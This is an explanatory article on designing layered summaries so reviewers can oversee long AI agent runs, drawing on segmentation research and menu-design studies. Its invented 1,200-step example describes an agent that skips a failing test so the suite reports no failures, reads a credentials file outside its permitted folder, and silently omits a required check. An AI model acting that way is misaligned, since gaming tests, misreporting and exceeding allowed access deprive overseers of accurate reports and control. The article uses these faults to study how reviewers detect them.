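# Layered summaries of long AI agent runs: overview first, details on demand

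## What a layered summary of an agent run is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one, until it decides the task is finished and writes a report. A *step* is one action and its result. A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final report, and the *trace* is the full record of the run's steps.

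A *layered summary* condenses the trace into several levels of detail. The reviewer starts at the *top level*, a short overview in which each line summarizes a group of steps, called a *segment*. The reviewer can then *drill down*, expanding a line to read the more detailed lines beneath it, and repeat this level by level down to the raw trace.

Most agent runs are too short to need a layered summary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from the daily work of 43 developers. The median session contained 15 tool-initiated steps, which are steps the agent took in response to a tool's output rather than a new user message. The 99th percentile was 1,107. But a session can hold several requests, and the 99th percentile for a single request was only 86, so requests that took a thousand steps were even rarer than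 sessions that long.

Hard tasks lead to longer runs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models on 100 software tasks chosen for their difficulty, and the median run took 33 to 166 steps, depending on the model. In *Building to the Test* (2026), runs of Claude with access to a test oracle (a program the agent could call to check its work) lasted 212 to 968 turns. Moonshot AI (2026), announcing its model Kimi K2.6, described one run of more than 4,000 tool calls over twelve hours, though this was a vendor's showcase and probably not typical.

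Reading a 1,200-step run at twenty seconds per step would take six hours and forty minutes. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily, with runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. The two whose runs reached 19 hours reported spending two hours or more afterwards making sense of the output.

Reviewers commonly have either the final output of a run or its raw log. *AgentClick* (2026), which proposes a review layer for agents that run in a terminal, criticizes current systems for hiding the trajectory by default and showing users only the final output. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes the raw log as a single long sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and outputs. A layered summary provides levels of detail between the two. *AgentStepper* shows short summaries of messages that a developer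 can open for detailed inspection. *AgentGUI* (2026) has four tabs that show the same trajectory at different levels of detail, which is a looser arrangement because switching tabs changes the detail of the whole run, not just one part as an expandable line does. Suh and colleagues draw the run as a tree whose branches are the directions the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out.

Suh and colleagues describe a researcher who returns in the morning to find that an agent has read more than 120 papers and run 46 experiments. Overnight it also dropped four of the six model families under consideration, and it chose a threshold for scoring answers that discarded the partially correct ones. Asking the agent questions works well when the researcher already knows what to ask about, but a researcher who hasn't heard of the threshold won't ask about it.

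Agents also write summaries for their own use. When a long session nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a digest. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such *compaction* in 9.7% of sessions. These digests are meant to help the model continue working, so a reviewer should not mistake one for an account of the run.

### Four reasons to open a run

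A reviewer may open a run to approve a result, find out whether anything went wrong, diagnose a known failure, or audit for actions the agent wasn't permitted to take. The reviewer needs different information from the top level of the summary for each purpose.

Approval depends mostly on what the agent produced. Vrdoljak and colleagues told the engineers who wrote their tasks to think like a maintainer deciding whether to merge a proposed change. Such a maintainer cares about correctness, regressions, scope, test quality and maintainability. The reviewer can judge most of that from the changed code, and turns to the trace when the code leaves a doubt, for instance about which checks the agent ran and when.

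Finding out whether anything went wrong is more open-ended, because the reviewer knows neither whether a fault exists nor what kind to look for. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), a report on OpenAI's internal figures, notes that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such faults. One part changes five behaviours in a software repository so that each violates the written requirements but the existing tests still pass. For example, one change replaces exact matching with semantic similarity in a scoring function, which alters what the score means. Another part uses real sessions in which the agent made a choice on its own and the user later objected, such as a cleanup that deleted saved data the user had wanted to keep.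 In both parts, the reviewer has no failed test or error message to show where to look.

When a reviewer knows that a run failed, they have a symptom and can work back from it. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) gave six people screen recordings of three web tasks that an agent had failed to complete and asked them why it had failed. Each person took between 867 and 973 seconds to find the problems, about five minutes a task. *AgentStepper*, with its breakpoints and stepping, also serves this job. Results from reviewing known failures transfer poorly to the previous job, I think because people who know that a run failed keep looking until they find the cause, while people who don't know can stop whenever the run looks fine.

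An audit for unauthorized actions compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. An agent can produce a flawless result and still have read a file without permission. The auditor needs paths, commands, accounts and network addresses, most of which a summary organised around the agent's goals would leave out as detail.

### Overview first

Ben Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996) is the paper usually cited for putting a short overview first. It gave designers of graphical displays the Visual Information-Seeking Mantra: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman had rediscovered this principle in ten projects. The paper also describes seven tasks that people perform on large collections of items, with examples from maps, databases and film catalogues. The right-hand column below applies these tasks to agent runs.

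| Task | What the user does | The same task in an agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Sees the entire collection | Reads the top level |
| Zoom | Moves in on items of interest | Expands one line |
| Filter | Removes uninteresting items | Keeps only file edits, or only commands that failed |
| Details-on-demand | Selects an item or group and gets its details | Opens a step in the trace |
| Relate | Views relationships among items | Finds every other step that touched the same file |
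| History | Keeps a record of actions, to undo, replay or refine them | Checks which lines are still unopened |
| Extract | Takes out a sub-collection and the query settings | Copies ten suspicious steps into a bug report |

The mantra includes only the first four. Of the rest, a reviewer of agent runs is likely to need "relate" most, because a step that reads a password and a step that sends data to an outside server may be in different segments and each look unremarkable alone.

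Shneiderman's paper offers almost no evidence that an overview should come before detail. It mentions two experiments, both on filtering. In the first, 18 chemistry students searched the table of elements faster and with fewer errors using sliders than using a fill-in form. In the second, 20 people with little experience of Boolean algebra composed and interpreted queries better with a picture of water flowing through pipes and filters than with a text interface. Neither experiment compared people who began from an overview with people who began elsewhere. Shneiderman called the mantra a starting point and wrote that the new tools would have to be "tamed and validated". He also gave a counterexample, in which a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list than with a map. Later critics gave that point more weight and argued for starting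 from a search.

Text summaries also differ from many of the visual displays Shneiderman had in mind, where the overview still contains every item, only smaller. A thousand cities appear as a thousand points, so an outlier is visible. When one line of text stands for a hundred steps, it contains none of them, and a person or, more often, a model has decided what to leave out. Any support the mantra has from visual displays therefore does not automatically extend to prose summaries.

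*Progressive disclosure*, the practice of showing the essentials first and the rest on request, comes from interface design and is older than the mantra. *The Xerox Star* (1989), a retrospective by several designers of the office workstation that Xerox introduced in 1981, uses that name for the principle of hiding detail until users ask for it or need it. For example, the Star's page-layout form showed no fields for the content and position of running headers until the user chose to have them. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* describes how, in 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM blocked the advanced functions of a word processor for beginners, who then learned the basic typing task faster than a control group. Nielsen, a usability specialist, also applies the idea to agents. He would show the outcome first, together with any decision that awaits approval, keep the full trace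 one click away, and stop at two levels. His general rule is to hide what people seldom use, and the Star's designers likewise relied on assumptions about which settings people would seldom change. That works for menus, but the one step worth reading in an agent run may be the rarest, and a frequency rule would hide it. Nielsen makes an exception for information critical to a decision, which belongs on the first level, but somebody has to recognise the critical step before they can apply the exception.

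### An invented run with three faults

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a library in a web application to its new major version. The existing tests must pass, the agent must stay inside the project folder, and before reporting it must run the integration check, a slow test of the whole application against a real database. The agent takes 1,200 steps, which in this simplified example divide evenly into 12 phases of 10 groups, with 10 steps in each group. The layered summary has 12 lines at the top level, one per phase, and 120 at the next, one per group, with the 1,200 steps beneath. A reviewer who expands one phase and then one group reads 12 phase lines, 10 group lines and 10 steps, for a total of 32 lines. Those 10 steps are less than one percent of the trace.

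The agent reports that the upgrade is complete and that the test suite shows no failures. The run contains three faults.

Fault A is step 731, where the agent marks a failing test as skipped. The test runner then counts no failures, so the report is accurate and misleading at once. Researchers who run coding benchmarks guard against this kind of thing: Vrdoljak and colleagues instruct every agent to leave the existing tests alone, and in some of their tasks a run that alters them scores zero. The researchers behind *Building to the Test* checked their own scoring runs for skipped or interrupted tests, because incomplete runs silently inflate the pass count. In the layered summary, the way down to step 731 might look like this:

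- Phase 8, steps 701–800: "Fixed the tests that broke after the upgrade"
  - Group 4, steps 731–740: "Resolved failures in the refund tests"
    - Step 731: an edit that adds a skip marker to one refund test

Fault B is step 902, in the first group of phase 10, where the agent reads a credentials file outside the project folder, perhaps to find the database address. Nothing in the finished code shows this, so a reviewer could read every changed line and approve the upgrade without learning of it.

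Fault C is that the agent never ran the integration check. The omission has no step number, so no line in the summary expands into it. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the instruction with the run.

If refunds stop working a month later, the developer who investigates will search the trace for the refund tests and probably reach step 731 in minutes. Finding the fault is harder for the reviewer on the day the run ends, who sees a clean test report and a dozen plausible lines. The layered summary puts every recorded step within a few clicks, but it also makes it easy for that reviewer to stop at the top level. Fourteen participants in the study by Suh and colleagues reported that the agent's decisions were clearer to them with the tree than with a standard chat workspace, but those reports don't measure the *detection rate*, the share of real problems that reviewers find. Does drilling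 down help reviewers find faults like these three, or do they read the top level and approve?

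## Cutting a long run by subgoal, time or resource

Whether a reviewer finds any of these three faults depends first on which steps share a line of the summary. Before anyone can summarize 1,200 steps, a person or a program has to divide them into segments. A program can cut the run by subgoal (what the agent was trying to achieve), time, or resource (the file, website, account or machine that a step touched). The choice can hide a step that would stand out under a different cut.

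Consecutive segments should at least cover every step of the run. The segmentation prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) requires a model to include every recorded action exactly once and in the original order, even mistakes, loops and actions with no effect. Software can check this without a model by confirming that each segment starts one step after the previous one ends, from step 1 to step 1,200. If there is a gap, no summary line covers the steps in it, and a reviewer can't reach them by drilling down.

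### How people divide an activity into events

People watching an everyday activity can say where one event ends and the next begins, and psychologists since Newtson have studied how they do it. *Episodes, events, and models* summarizes Newtson's three hypotheses: many distinctive changes happen together at a boundary, some boundaries are sharper than others, and events form a hierarchy of parts and wholes. In an example from *The metacontrol of event segmentation*, buying a coffee consists of entering the café, ordering and leaving, each of which has smaller parts.

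Event Segmentation Theory, developed by Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues, attributes the boundaries to failed predictions. An observer uses a mental model of the current situation to predict what comes next. When the prediction fails, the observer closes the event and opens a new one. *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition* lists changes that can trigger this, including changes in people, objects, goals, causes and place. Failed predictions can't be the whole explanation, since people also perceive boundaries at changes they could foresee, as *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* points out.

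The same person can divide an activity coarsely or finely on request. In *IBES*, a study of a tool for writing instructions, participants divided an activity with a notebook into 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine events on average, and one with a pump into 6.1 or 18.1, so each coarse event contained roughly three fine ones. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* describes earlier work showing that coarse and fine boundaries also line up in time when separate groups mark them. In the paper's own study, new participants rated the strength of boundaries that others had marked in a film, and they gave higher ratings to the boundaries that more observers had agreed on.

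This is decent support for a summary whose levels nest, with the strongest boundaries at the top. It doesn't show whether such a summary helps people find faults, because the participants watched the whole activity and had no hidden error to look for. Goals, objects and places often change together, which is why people agree on so many boundaries. But an agent can go somewhere new while its goal stays the same, as happens at step 902.

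### By subgoal

The easiest way to get subgoals is from the agent's own plan. Many agents write a list of planned actions and tick them off, so a program can group each step under the item the agent was working on and copy that item's status.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind for systems in which a central agent, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialist agents. Its three levels come from Activity Theory, a framework for understanding human practices. An *activity* has a broad motive, such as organizing a volunteer event. *Actions* are the goal-directed steps that carry it out, such as coordinating volunteers, and *operations* are the concrete routines, such as sending emails. In DiLLS, the activity is answering the user's query. The top view is a table of the system's plans, showing the actions in each plan, their status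 (completed, failed or not started), the agents involved and the progress made. The action view lists the operations within an action and summarizes each result, and the operation view shows the log itself.

DiLLS adds a layer between actions and operations that groups consecutive operations by whether the orchestrator judged that it was making progress. Structured prompts ask the orchestrator for that judgement during the run. If it judges eight operations "yes, yes, yes, no, no, no, yes, yes", the table shows three segments, each with a short summary, and clicking the middle one shows the operations where the agent stalled. Twelve developers tried the tool against a plain chronological log. This grouping suits a reviewer who wants to know where an agent got stuck, but it only separates out trouble that the agent noticed. Marking the refund test as skipped at step 731 turns a failing suite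 into a passing one, so the agent would very likely have called it progress, and the step would sit inside a "yes" segment.

The plan can also change during a run. Suppose the agent in the invented run starts with a plan whose last item is "Run the integration check". Around step 700, when many tests fail, it writes a new plan without that item. A summary built on the first plan shows the check as not started, which reveals fault C, but it puts about 500 later steps under headings the agent had stopped following. A summary built on the final plan has tidy headings and shows every item as complete, but it omits the check.

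The remedy is to keep every version of the plan with the step at which the agent adopted it, divide each stretch of the run according to the plan in force at the time, and list the items that disappeared between versions. DiLLS does most of this. It shows successive plans with a warning icon between them, and hovering over the icon brings up the system's explanation of the failure. It also tags the actions that a later plan affects or updates. But even a current plan lists only what the agent intended to do. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners, one of whom often had to work out by hand whether the agents' actions matched the plan, because the log didn't record it.

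When an agent delegates work to subagents, the run can be cut at each delegation without extra labelling, because each delegation has an instruction, a start and an end. Tracing software commonly stores delegations as nested *spans*. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of conventions for recording what software does, a span is one unit of activity, such as a call to a model or a tool. Spans can contain other spans, so a subagent's span contains everything the subagent did. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) includes converters for six trace formats. Four of these formats are nested, including those of OpenTelemetry and the commercial platforms LangSmith and Langfuse, while ordinary chat logs come out as a flat list.

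Huang and colleagues give an example of what the nesting can reveal. A coordinator sends questions about an actor to two workers, and the final answer is correct, so the run as a whole is labeled a success. The lower levels show that one worker spent eight search cycles on two wrong names. The other, asked to confirm that the man is an actor, reasoned that he is a software engineer and then answered "yes".

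The delegation tree fails when a run has little delegation. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) notes that span structure depends on how developers instrumented the system as well as on the agent. In the invented run, a single agent does everything, so the tree is one parent with 1,200 steps beneath it. Systems with many agents have the opposite problem, because a manager's messages repeat what its subagents did. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by expanding the subagents' actions into one ordered list and treating the manager's messages mainly as context.

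User requests also provide ready-made boundaries. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) starts a segment at each user message and ends it when the agent signals that it has finished. This works for a long session of short requests, although later requests can overwrite earlier work. It leaves a single request that took 1,200 steps as one segment.

If a run has neither a usable plan nor delegations, a model can read the trace and assign the subgoals. *Marathoner* (2026) prompts the model to start a new phase whenever the agent's objective, strategy or type of work changes substantially, and to record what the agent did and what resulted. The prompt warns against starting a phase for every command and against merging different objectives. *HISR* (2026), whose prompt was written for agents in simulated households, favours more and shorter segments and treats a low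 count as a sign that the cut is too coarse. Wang and colleagues used more specific signals for research agents: a change in the search target, the set of candidate answers, the time period, the test for accepting an answer, or the aim of the reasoning. They kept reworded queries and retries in their original segment. They then audited a sample of the results, and people made the final decision on any boundary they changed.

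A model that names a segment by its main purpose tends to leave out the detours. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) builds a memory for agents that operate graphical interfaces. For each segment, it stores an intent, an observed effect, a summary of the actions and a success label of yes, no or uncertain. It keeps the first and last screenshots and discards those in between. That may be enough to help an agent repeat a task, but a reviewer wants to see the middle. The *Consistent Plan-Act* prompt partly compensates by listing the actions in each segment that depart from its subgoal. That list might still omit step 902, where the agent read a credentials file without permission, because it was looking for a database address, which does serve the subgoal.

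### By time

Fixed windows cut a run at regular intervals, such as every 100 steps or every hour, so the program doesn't have to judge where to cut. But some cuts separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that a model evaluating such a fragment may hallucinate or penalize the agent unfairly. Its method instead cuts at the first suitable point, or at a maximum length if none comes sooner.

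*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) combines size limits with events in the log. Its program closes a segment before it passes 32,000 characters or 80 steps. Once a segment has at least eight steps and 10,000 characters, the program may cut earlier, after a finishing step or before work passes to another role. It may also cut where the last explicit test verdict changes between pass and fail, which requires only the 10,000 characters. Each segment after the first comes with up to five steps from the previous one to give the summarizing model context. The test-verdict rule suits fault A rather well. The refund tests go from failing to passing just after step 731, so a cut there would leave the skip marker among the last steps of its segment.

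Pauses are another time-based signal for where to cut. Agents don't rest, so a long gap between timestamps usually means a slow command, a wait for human approval or an outage at the model's provider. The program cuts after the slow step returns its result. The typical failure is a boundary caused by a busy server, unrelated to the task. When several subagents work in parallel, one agent's activity also hides another's wait.

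A program can also cut a run where the content of the work changes. Hearst's *Multi-Paragraph Segmentation of Expository Text* and its longer journal version, *Text Tiling* (1997), describe an early algorithm for this, TextTiling. It assumes that a text keeps using the same words while it stays on one topic. Hearst split a text into strings of 20 words, compared the six strings before each gap with the six after it, and put boundaries where the similarity dipped.

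The method can be applied to a list of steps by using each step in place of a string of words. The eight steps below come from the invented run, with common words such as "read" and "edit" removed. The example compares two steps on each side of a gap to keep the arithmetic short.

| Step | What the agent did | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 897 | Edited the upgrade guide | docs, guide |
| 898 | Read the guide again | docs, guide |
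| 899 | Edited the changelog | docs, changelog |
| 900 | Edited the guide | docs, guide |
| 901 | Read the database settings | config, database |
| 902 | Read a credentials file outside the project | home, credentials |
| 903 | Edited the database settings | config, database |
| 904 | Read the database settings | config, database |

First, the program counts the words in the two steps before each gap and in the two steps after it. Then it computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts:

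$$\cos(L,R)=\frac{L\cdot R}{\lVert L\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the lists of word counts for the blocks before and after the gap. The numerator is the sum of the products of each word's two counts, and $\lVert L\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in $L$. The result is 1 when the blocks use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Steps 899 and 900 share no word with steps 901 and 902, so the gap between 900 and 901 scores 0. Hearst then smoothed the scores, but a list this short doesn't need smoothing.

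The program then computes a *depth score* for each gap. It moves left from the gap for as long as the similarity rises and measures the total rise, does the same to the right, and adds the two rises. For the gap between 900 and 901, the rises are 0.87 and 0.71, so the depth score is 1.58.

| Gap between steps | Similarity | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| 898 and 899 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 899 and 900 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
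| 900 and 901 | 0.00 | 1.57 |
| 901 and 902 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 902 and 903 | 0.71 | 0 |

The cutoff is the mean depth minus half the standard deviation, here 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11, so it adapts to each text. Three gaps exceed it. Hearst also required at least three strings between boundaries and gave the deepest gaps priority. These rules remove the two shallow neighbours and leave one boundary, between steps 900 and 901. That boundary is correct, because the agent had finished with the documentation and started on the database.

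It also hides fault B, because step 902 ends up inside the database segment even though it shares no words with any other step in the list. Hearst introduced the spacing rule partly because magazine articles contain single-sentence paragraphs that don't need their own segment, but in an agent run a single odd step may be the one worth reading.

*Improving Unsupervised Dialogue Topic Segmentation with Utterance-Pair Coherence Scoring* (2021) adapted the algorithm to conversations by replacing the word counts with a model that scores how related two neighbouring utterances are. That version may suit agents better, since two steps can be related without sharing any words. Neither version has an exact set of correct boundaries to match. When Hearst had seven readers mark topic changes in each of thirteen magazine articles, they often disagreed about where the boundaries were, and she counted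 a boundary as real if at least three readers had marked it.

### By resource

A program can cut a run by resource without using a model to guess each step's purpose. It reads each step's arguments to find what the step touched: the path for a file edit, the host name for a page visit, the account for a login, or the machine for a remote command. It then groups steps that touched the same thing, wherever they fall in the run, and merges small groups into larger ones, such as files into folders and pages into sites.

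Grouping steps by resource requires identifying which resources each step used, which is hard. A command can name three files, and a test run can read hundreds, so a step may belong on several lines. If each step can appear on only one line, the system needs a rule for choosing the resource, and for review that should probably be the most unusual one. A script can also open a file whose name isn't in the command, and that step looks like any other unless the system also records file access at a level below the agent. Grouping by resource also loses the order of events, so a line for one file doesn't explain why the agent kept returning to it.

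*AgentStepper* comes close to a resource view. It shows the agent's code changes as a commit history beside a conversation of one-sentence summaries, so a developer can follow how the repository changes during the run. The history leaves out reads, so it would miss step 902, which changed nothing. A resource cut meant for audits has to include everything the agent opened.

### Whether cutting helps a model locate an error

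Several teams in 2026 tested whether a model finds errors better when it works through a run in pieces than when it reads the whole trace at once. Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, reported the largest gains. They used TRAIL, a public set of 148 OpenTelemetry traces from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. People had marked 841 errors at particular spans in these traces. The Deepchecks system has GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, with some context from neighbouring spans, and then score the agent as a whole on matters such as planning. On GAIA, 82.3% of the spans it flagged matched a marked error, against 29.2% when the same model read the entire trace at once. On SWE-bench, the figures were 86.0% and 7.0%.

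These figures need some discounting because they measure how often a flagged span was correct and leave out errors the system missed. The labels are also inconsistent. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that kept making the same malformed call, where the annotators blamed the tool in two steps and the model in the next two. Still, it seems clear that judging whole traces works poorly on this data. About 23% of the SWE-bench traces didn't fit into GPT-5.4's context. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 143 of the TRAIL traces. GPT-4o never picked the exact step that was marked, came within two steps on 18% of traces, and did worse than always guessing the middle step.

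Zhang and colleagues, who had no commercial product to promote, got a more mixed result on a harder question. They collected 1,140 failed runs with a mean length of 156 steps and tested whether a model could find the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the exact step in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log and in 5.3% when it went through the log step by step, so splitting the log into small pieces didn't help by itself. A method that summarizes segments, builds an outline from the summaries, and uses both to choose which original steps to reread named the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps of the reference in 37.4%. In the longest fifth of the runs, those with 221 steps or more, whole-log reading found the exact step in 1.9% and the segment method in 23.6%.

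The method has other parts, so its results can't be credited to the segments alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the summaries, outline and chosen steps with evenly spaced excerpts, accuracy on a 200-run subset fell from 28.0% to 22.0%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The exact step is also an uncertain target, because pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

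Wang and colleagues gave every method the same ready-made segments, about twelve per run, and asked which ones contained errors. GPT-5.4 scored 33.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, when it marked the segments in a single pass. It scored 52.5 with a procedure that tracks the agent's claims and checks the evidence for each. Identifying the first faulty segment was harder, and the two methods scored 14.9% and 20.8%. So good segments alone don't make errors easy to find. The annotations also support inspecting successful runs, since 36.9% of them contained at least one faulty segment.

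When such a model points to a step, a layered summary should link to the segment around it, because in these results the model is more often near the fault than on it. The summary also needs a rule for combining verdicts on single steps into verdicts on their parents. By default, Madvil and colleagues mark a parent as failed if any child failed, and they concede that this lets a trivial formatting error count against a whole run. The problem is worse in long runs. If 2% of steps had a minor failure, independently of one another, this rule would mark as failed 18% of the ten-step groups in the invented run and 87% of its phases. Their system also supports a threshold, so that a parent fails only when enough of its children do.

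### The 1,200-step run, cut three ways

The subgoal cut keeps the run's 12 phases. Suppose the agent worked for eight hours at an even pace, so that each hourly line of the time cut covers 150 steps. Suppose also that the resource cut sorts the steps into six lines: source files (610 steps), test files (240), test runs and package installation (214), settings and other project files (95), websites (40), and files outside the project folder (1).

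| Cut | Fault A, the skipped test (step 731) | Fault B, the credentials read (step 902) | Fault C, the missing integration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | Phase 8, "Fixed the tests that broke after the upgrade", then group 4 | One of 100 steps in phase 10, "Updated the database settings" | No line, unless the cut follows a plan that lists the check |
| Time | Fifth hour, mixed with all of phase 7 | Second step of the seventh hour | No line, but no long wait either |
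| Resource | Test files, then the refund tests | Alone on a top-level line | No line, and no database among the resources |

The subgoal cut hides step 902 because the step was useful to its subgoal. Under the resource cut, the step gets its own line at the top level, "Files outside the project folder: 1 step", so a reviewer can see it without already suspecting a problem. The developer had told the agent to stay inside that folder.

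None of the three cuts exposes fault A that clearly. The subgoal cut at least leads a reviewer to it, since anyone who wonders how the agent fixed the tests would open phase 8. The resource cut is slightly better because it prompts the reviewer to ask why the agent edited the tests. The developer wanted the existing tests to pass, so any edit to a test file needs a reason, and a second-level line for the refund tests would collect every edit to them in one place. The hourly cut is the worst here, because its line for the fifth hour has to describe two phases.

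Fault C is an integration check that never ran, so no recorded step corresponds to it. It appears at the top level only if the run is cut by a plan that still lists the check, not if a model derives the subgoals from the recorded steps. Cutting by time gives a weaker hint. If each of the eight hours contains 150 steps, a developer who knows that the check takes forty minutes can infer that it probably didn't run.

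### Two cuts at once

The three faults are reasons to cut the same steps both by subgoal and by resource. The two cuts together need 18 lines at the top level, and the reviewer can reach step 902 through either. The resource line shows that the agent opened the credentials file but not why, so every step should keep its number in both cuts. A reviewer who finds that line can then jump to phase 10 and see what the agent was doing at the time.

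People who debug agents give some support for this. Practitioners told Sheng and colleagues that related behaviours may sit far apart in a log, such as one at the beginning and one in the middle, and that they wanted to analyze them together. DiLLS therefore keeps the plan as its main structure and lets the user filter for the same agent or intention across successive plans. Madvil and colleagues give a comparable case for models. People had marked four problems in a run where an agent failed to find figures in a video and made them up. Scoring the agent as a whole caught three of the problems, scoring span by span caught two, and the two methods together caught all four.

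Using two cuts makes the top level longer, and a reviewer in a hurry may read one list and skip the other. None of these studies compared reviewers who had one cut with reviewers who had two. If there is room for only one, it is reasonable to choose it based on the reviewer's purpose. Someone diagnosing a known failure will mostly want subgoals, because the symptom usually belongs to some part of the task. An auditor should start with resources.

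## How many levels, and how many lines at each

Once the run is divided into parts, someone has to decide how many lines the reviewer sees at a time and how many nested lines the reviewer must open to reach a step. For a given run, using fewer levels makes the lists longer.

Suppose a run of $N$ steps has $d$ levels with $b$ lines in each list, counting the trace as the lowest level. Then $b^d = N$, so $b$ is the $d$-th root of $N$. If the reviewer reads a whole list before choosing a line, the time to reach one step is about

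$$T = d\,(b\,t + k)$$

where $t$ is the time to read a line and $k$ the time to open one. The table uses the 1,200-step run, with 4 seconds to read a line and 2 seconds to open one. It also assumes that the reviewer picks the right line with probability $q = 0.85$ at each level, so the chance of arriving without a wrong turn is $q^d$. All three values are invented.

| Levels | Lines in each list | Lines read on the way | Time to reach one step | Chance of no wrong turn |
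|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 69 | 281 s | 0.72 |
| 3 | 11 | 32 | 134 s | 0.61 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 102 s | 0.52 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 93 s | 0.44 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 90 s | 0.38 |

Going from two levels to four cuts the reviewer's time by almost two thirds, but with four levels the reviewer follows a wrong branch nearly half the time. A fifth level saves only another ten seconds.

Wrong turns also take time. If the reviewer notices each one, starts again from the top and has the same chance as before, the average time to arrive is $T/q^d$. That gives 389 seconds for two levels, 217 for three and 196 for four, so four levels are still fastest. Three levels become faster than four when $q$ falls below about 0.77, and two become faster than three only below about 0.47. This calculation favors deep trees because it gives every tree the same $q$. A top line in the four-level tree has to describe about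 200 steps, compared with 35 in the two-level tree, so it is vaguer and probably harder to judge.

### The optimum on paper

The formula comes from research on computer menus. *depth vs breadth of hierarchical menu*, a 2015 post by the blogger sosteneslekule, reproduces a book chapter by Kent Norman that explains it. Lee and MacGregor published the analysis in 1985 for videotext, an early kind of online database that people searched through menus. Their $k$ combines the time to press a key with the time the computer takes to respond. They considered readers who go through every option and readers who stop at the first suitable one, after about half the list.

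Setting the derivative of $T$ with respect to $b$ to zero gives the best list length for a reader who goes through every option:

$$b\,(\ln b - 1) = \frac{k}{t}$$

The equation no longer contains the number of items, so on this model a longer run needs more levels, and the lists stay the same length. Lee and MacGregor found their optimum numerically, at about four options for slow readers (1 second per option) and seven for fast ones (0.25 seconds), with 1.5 seconds for the key press and response. The equation gives the same answers. With the invented values for agent runs, it gives just over three lines, because opening a line takes little time compared with reading one. Ten lines would be optimal only if opening a line took thirteen times as long as reading it.

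A three-line list would be a poor design, for reasons the model leaves out. Norman's chapter lists several, including that general categories take more words to describe than specific items. In 1986, Paap and Roske-Hofstrand extended the analysis to menus with group headings, where the reader finds the right heading and then reads only the options under it. The optimal number of options per menu then rises well above eight. Longer lists also work well when the options are in order. Landauer and Nachbar had people find one of 4,096 numbers or alphabetized words on a touch screen, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 choices at a time, and people were fastest with 16. Numbered steps give a reviewer the same advantage only if the reviewer already has a step number, for instance from a bug report.

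People don't have to remember a menu's options, because the menu stays on the screen while they read it (Dix, 2010, *menu breadth*). But the limit of seven items that designers often cite comes from G. A. Miller's 1956 paper on the span of immediate memory.

### What people did with real menus

D. P. Miller (1981) arranged the same 64 words as six levels of two choices, three levels of four, two levels of eight, and a single list. Two levels of eight was fastest, with an error rate below 1%, while six levels of two and the single list each took about twice as long. The single list was at a disadvantage because its words weren't sorted by category. When Snowberry, Parkinson and Sisson repeated the experiment with a sorted list, that list did slightly better than two levels of eight. Kiger's 22 participants, who searched a simulated information service with 64 entries, were slowest and made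 the most errors with six levels of two.

Larson and Czerwinski of Microsoft Research, in *Web Page Design* (1998), used a larger collection than Miller's, and their participants couldn't study it beforehand as his had. They built three hierarchies of 512 items from an encyclopedia: 8×8×8, 16×32 and 32×16, with the number of top-level categories given first. Nineteen experienced web users made eight searches in each.

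| Tree | Mean search time | Searches abandoned after five minutes | Lostness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×32 | 36 s | 2 | 0.38 |
| 32×16 | 46 s | 3 | 0.49 |
| 8×8×8 | 58 s | 9 | 0.63 |

The lostness score compares the pages a person visited with the shortest path, and a score above 0.5 counts as lost. People were significantly slower with the three-level tree than with either of the other two, whose times didn't differ significantly. Only two of the 19 people preferred the tree in which they had been fastest, and 11 liked 32×16 best.

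The formula predicts the opposite order, since a reader passes 24 labels in the three-level tree and 48 in the others. Larson and Czerwinski suggest that the eight top-level labels were too general to choose between. That would be a problem of *information scent*, the clues a line's wording gives about the value of what lies beneath it. The result is limited because only 128 of the 512 items appeared in all three trees, and an editor chose the categories without testing them on users.

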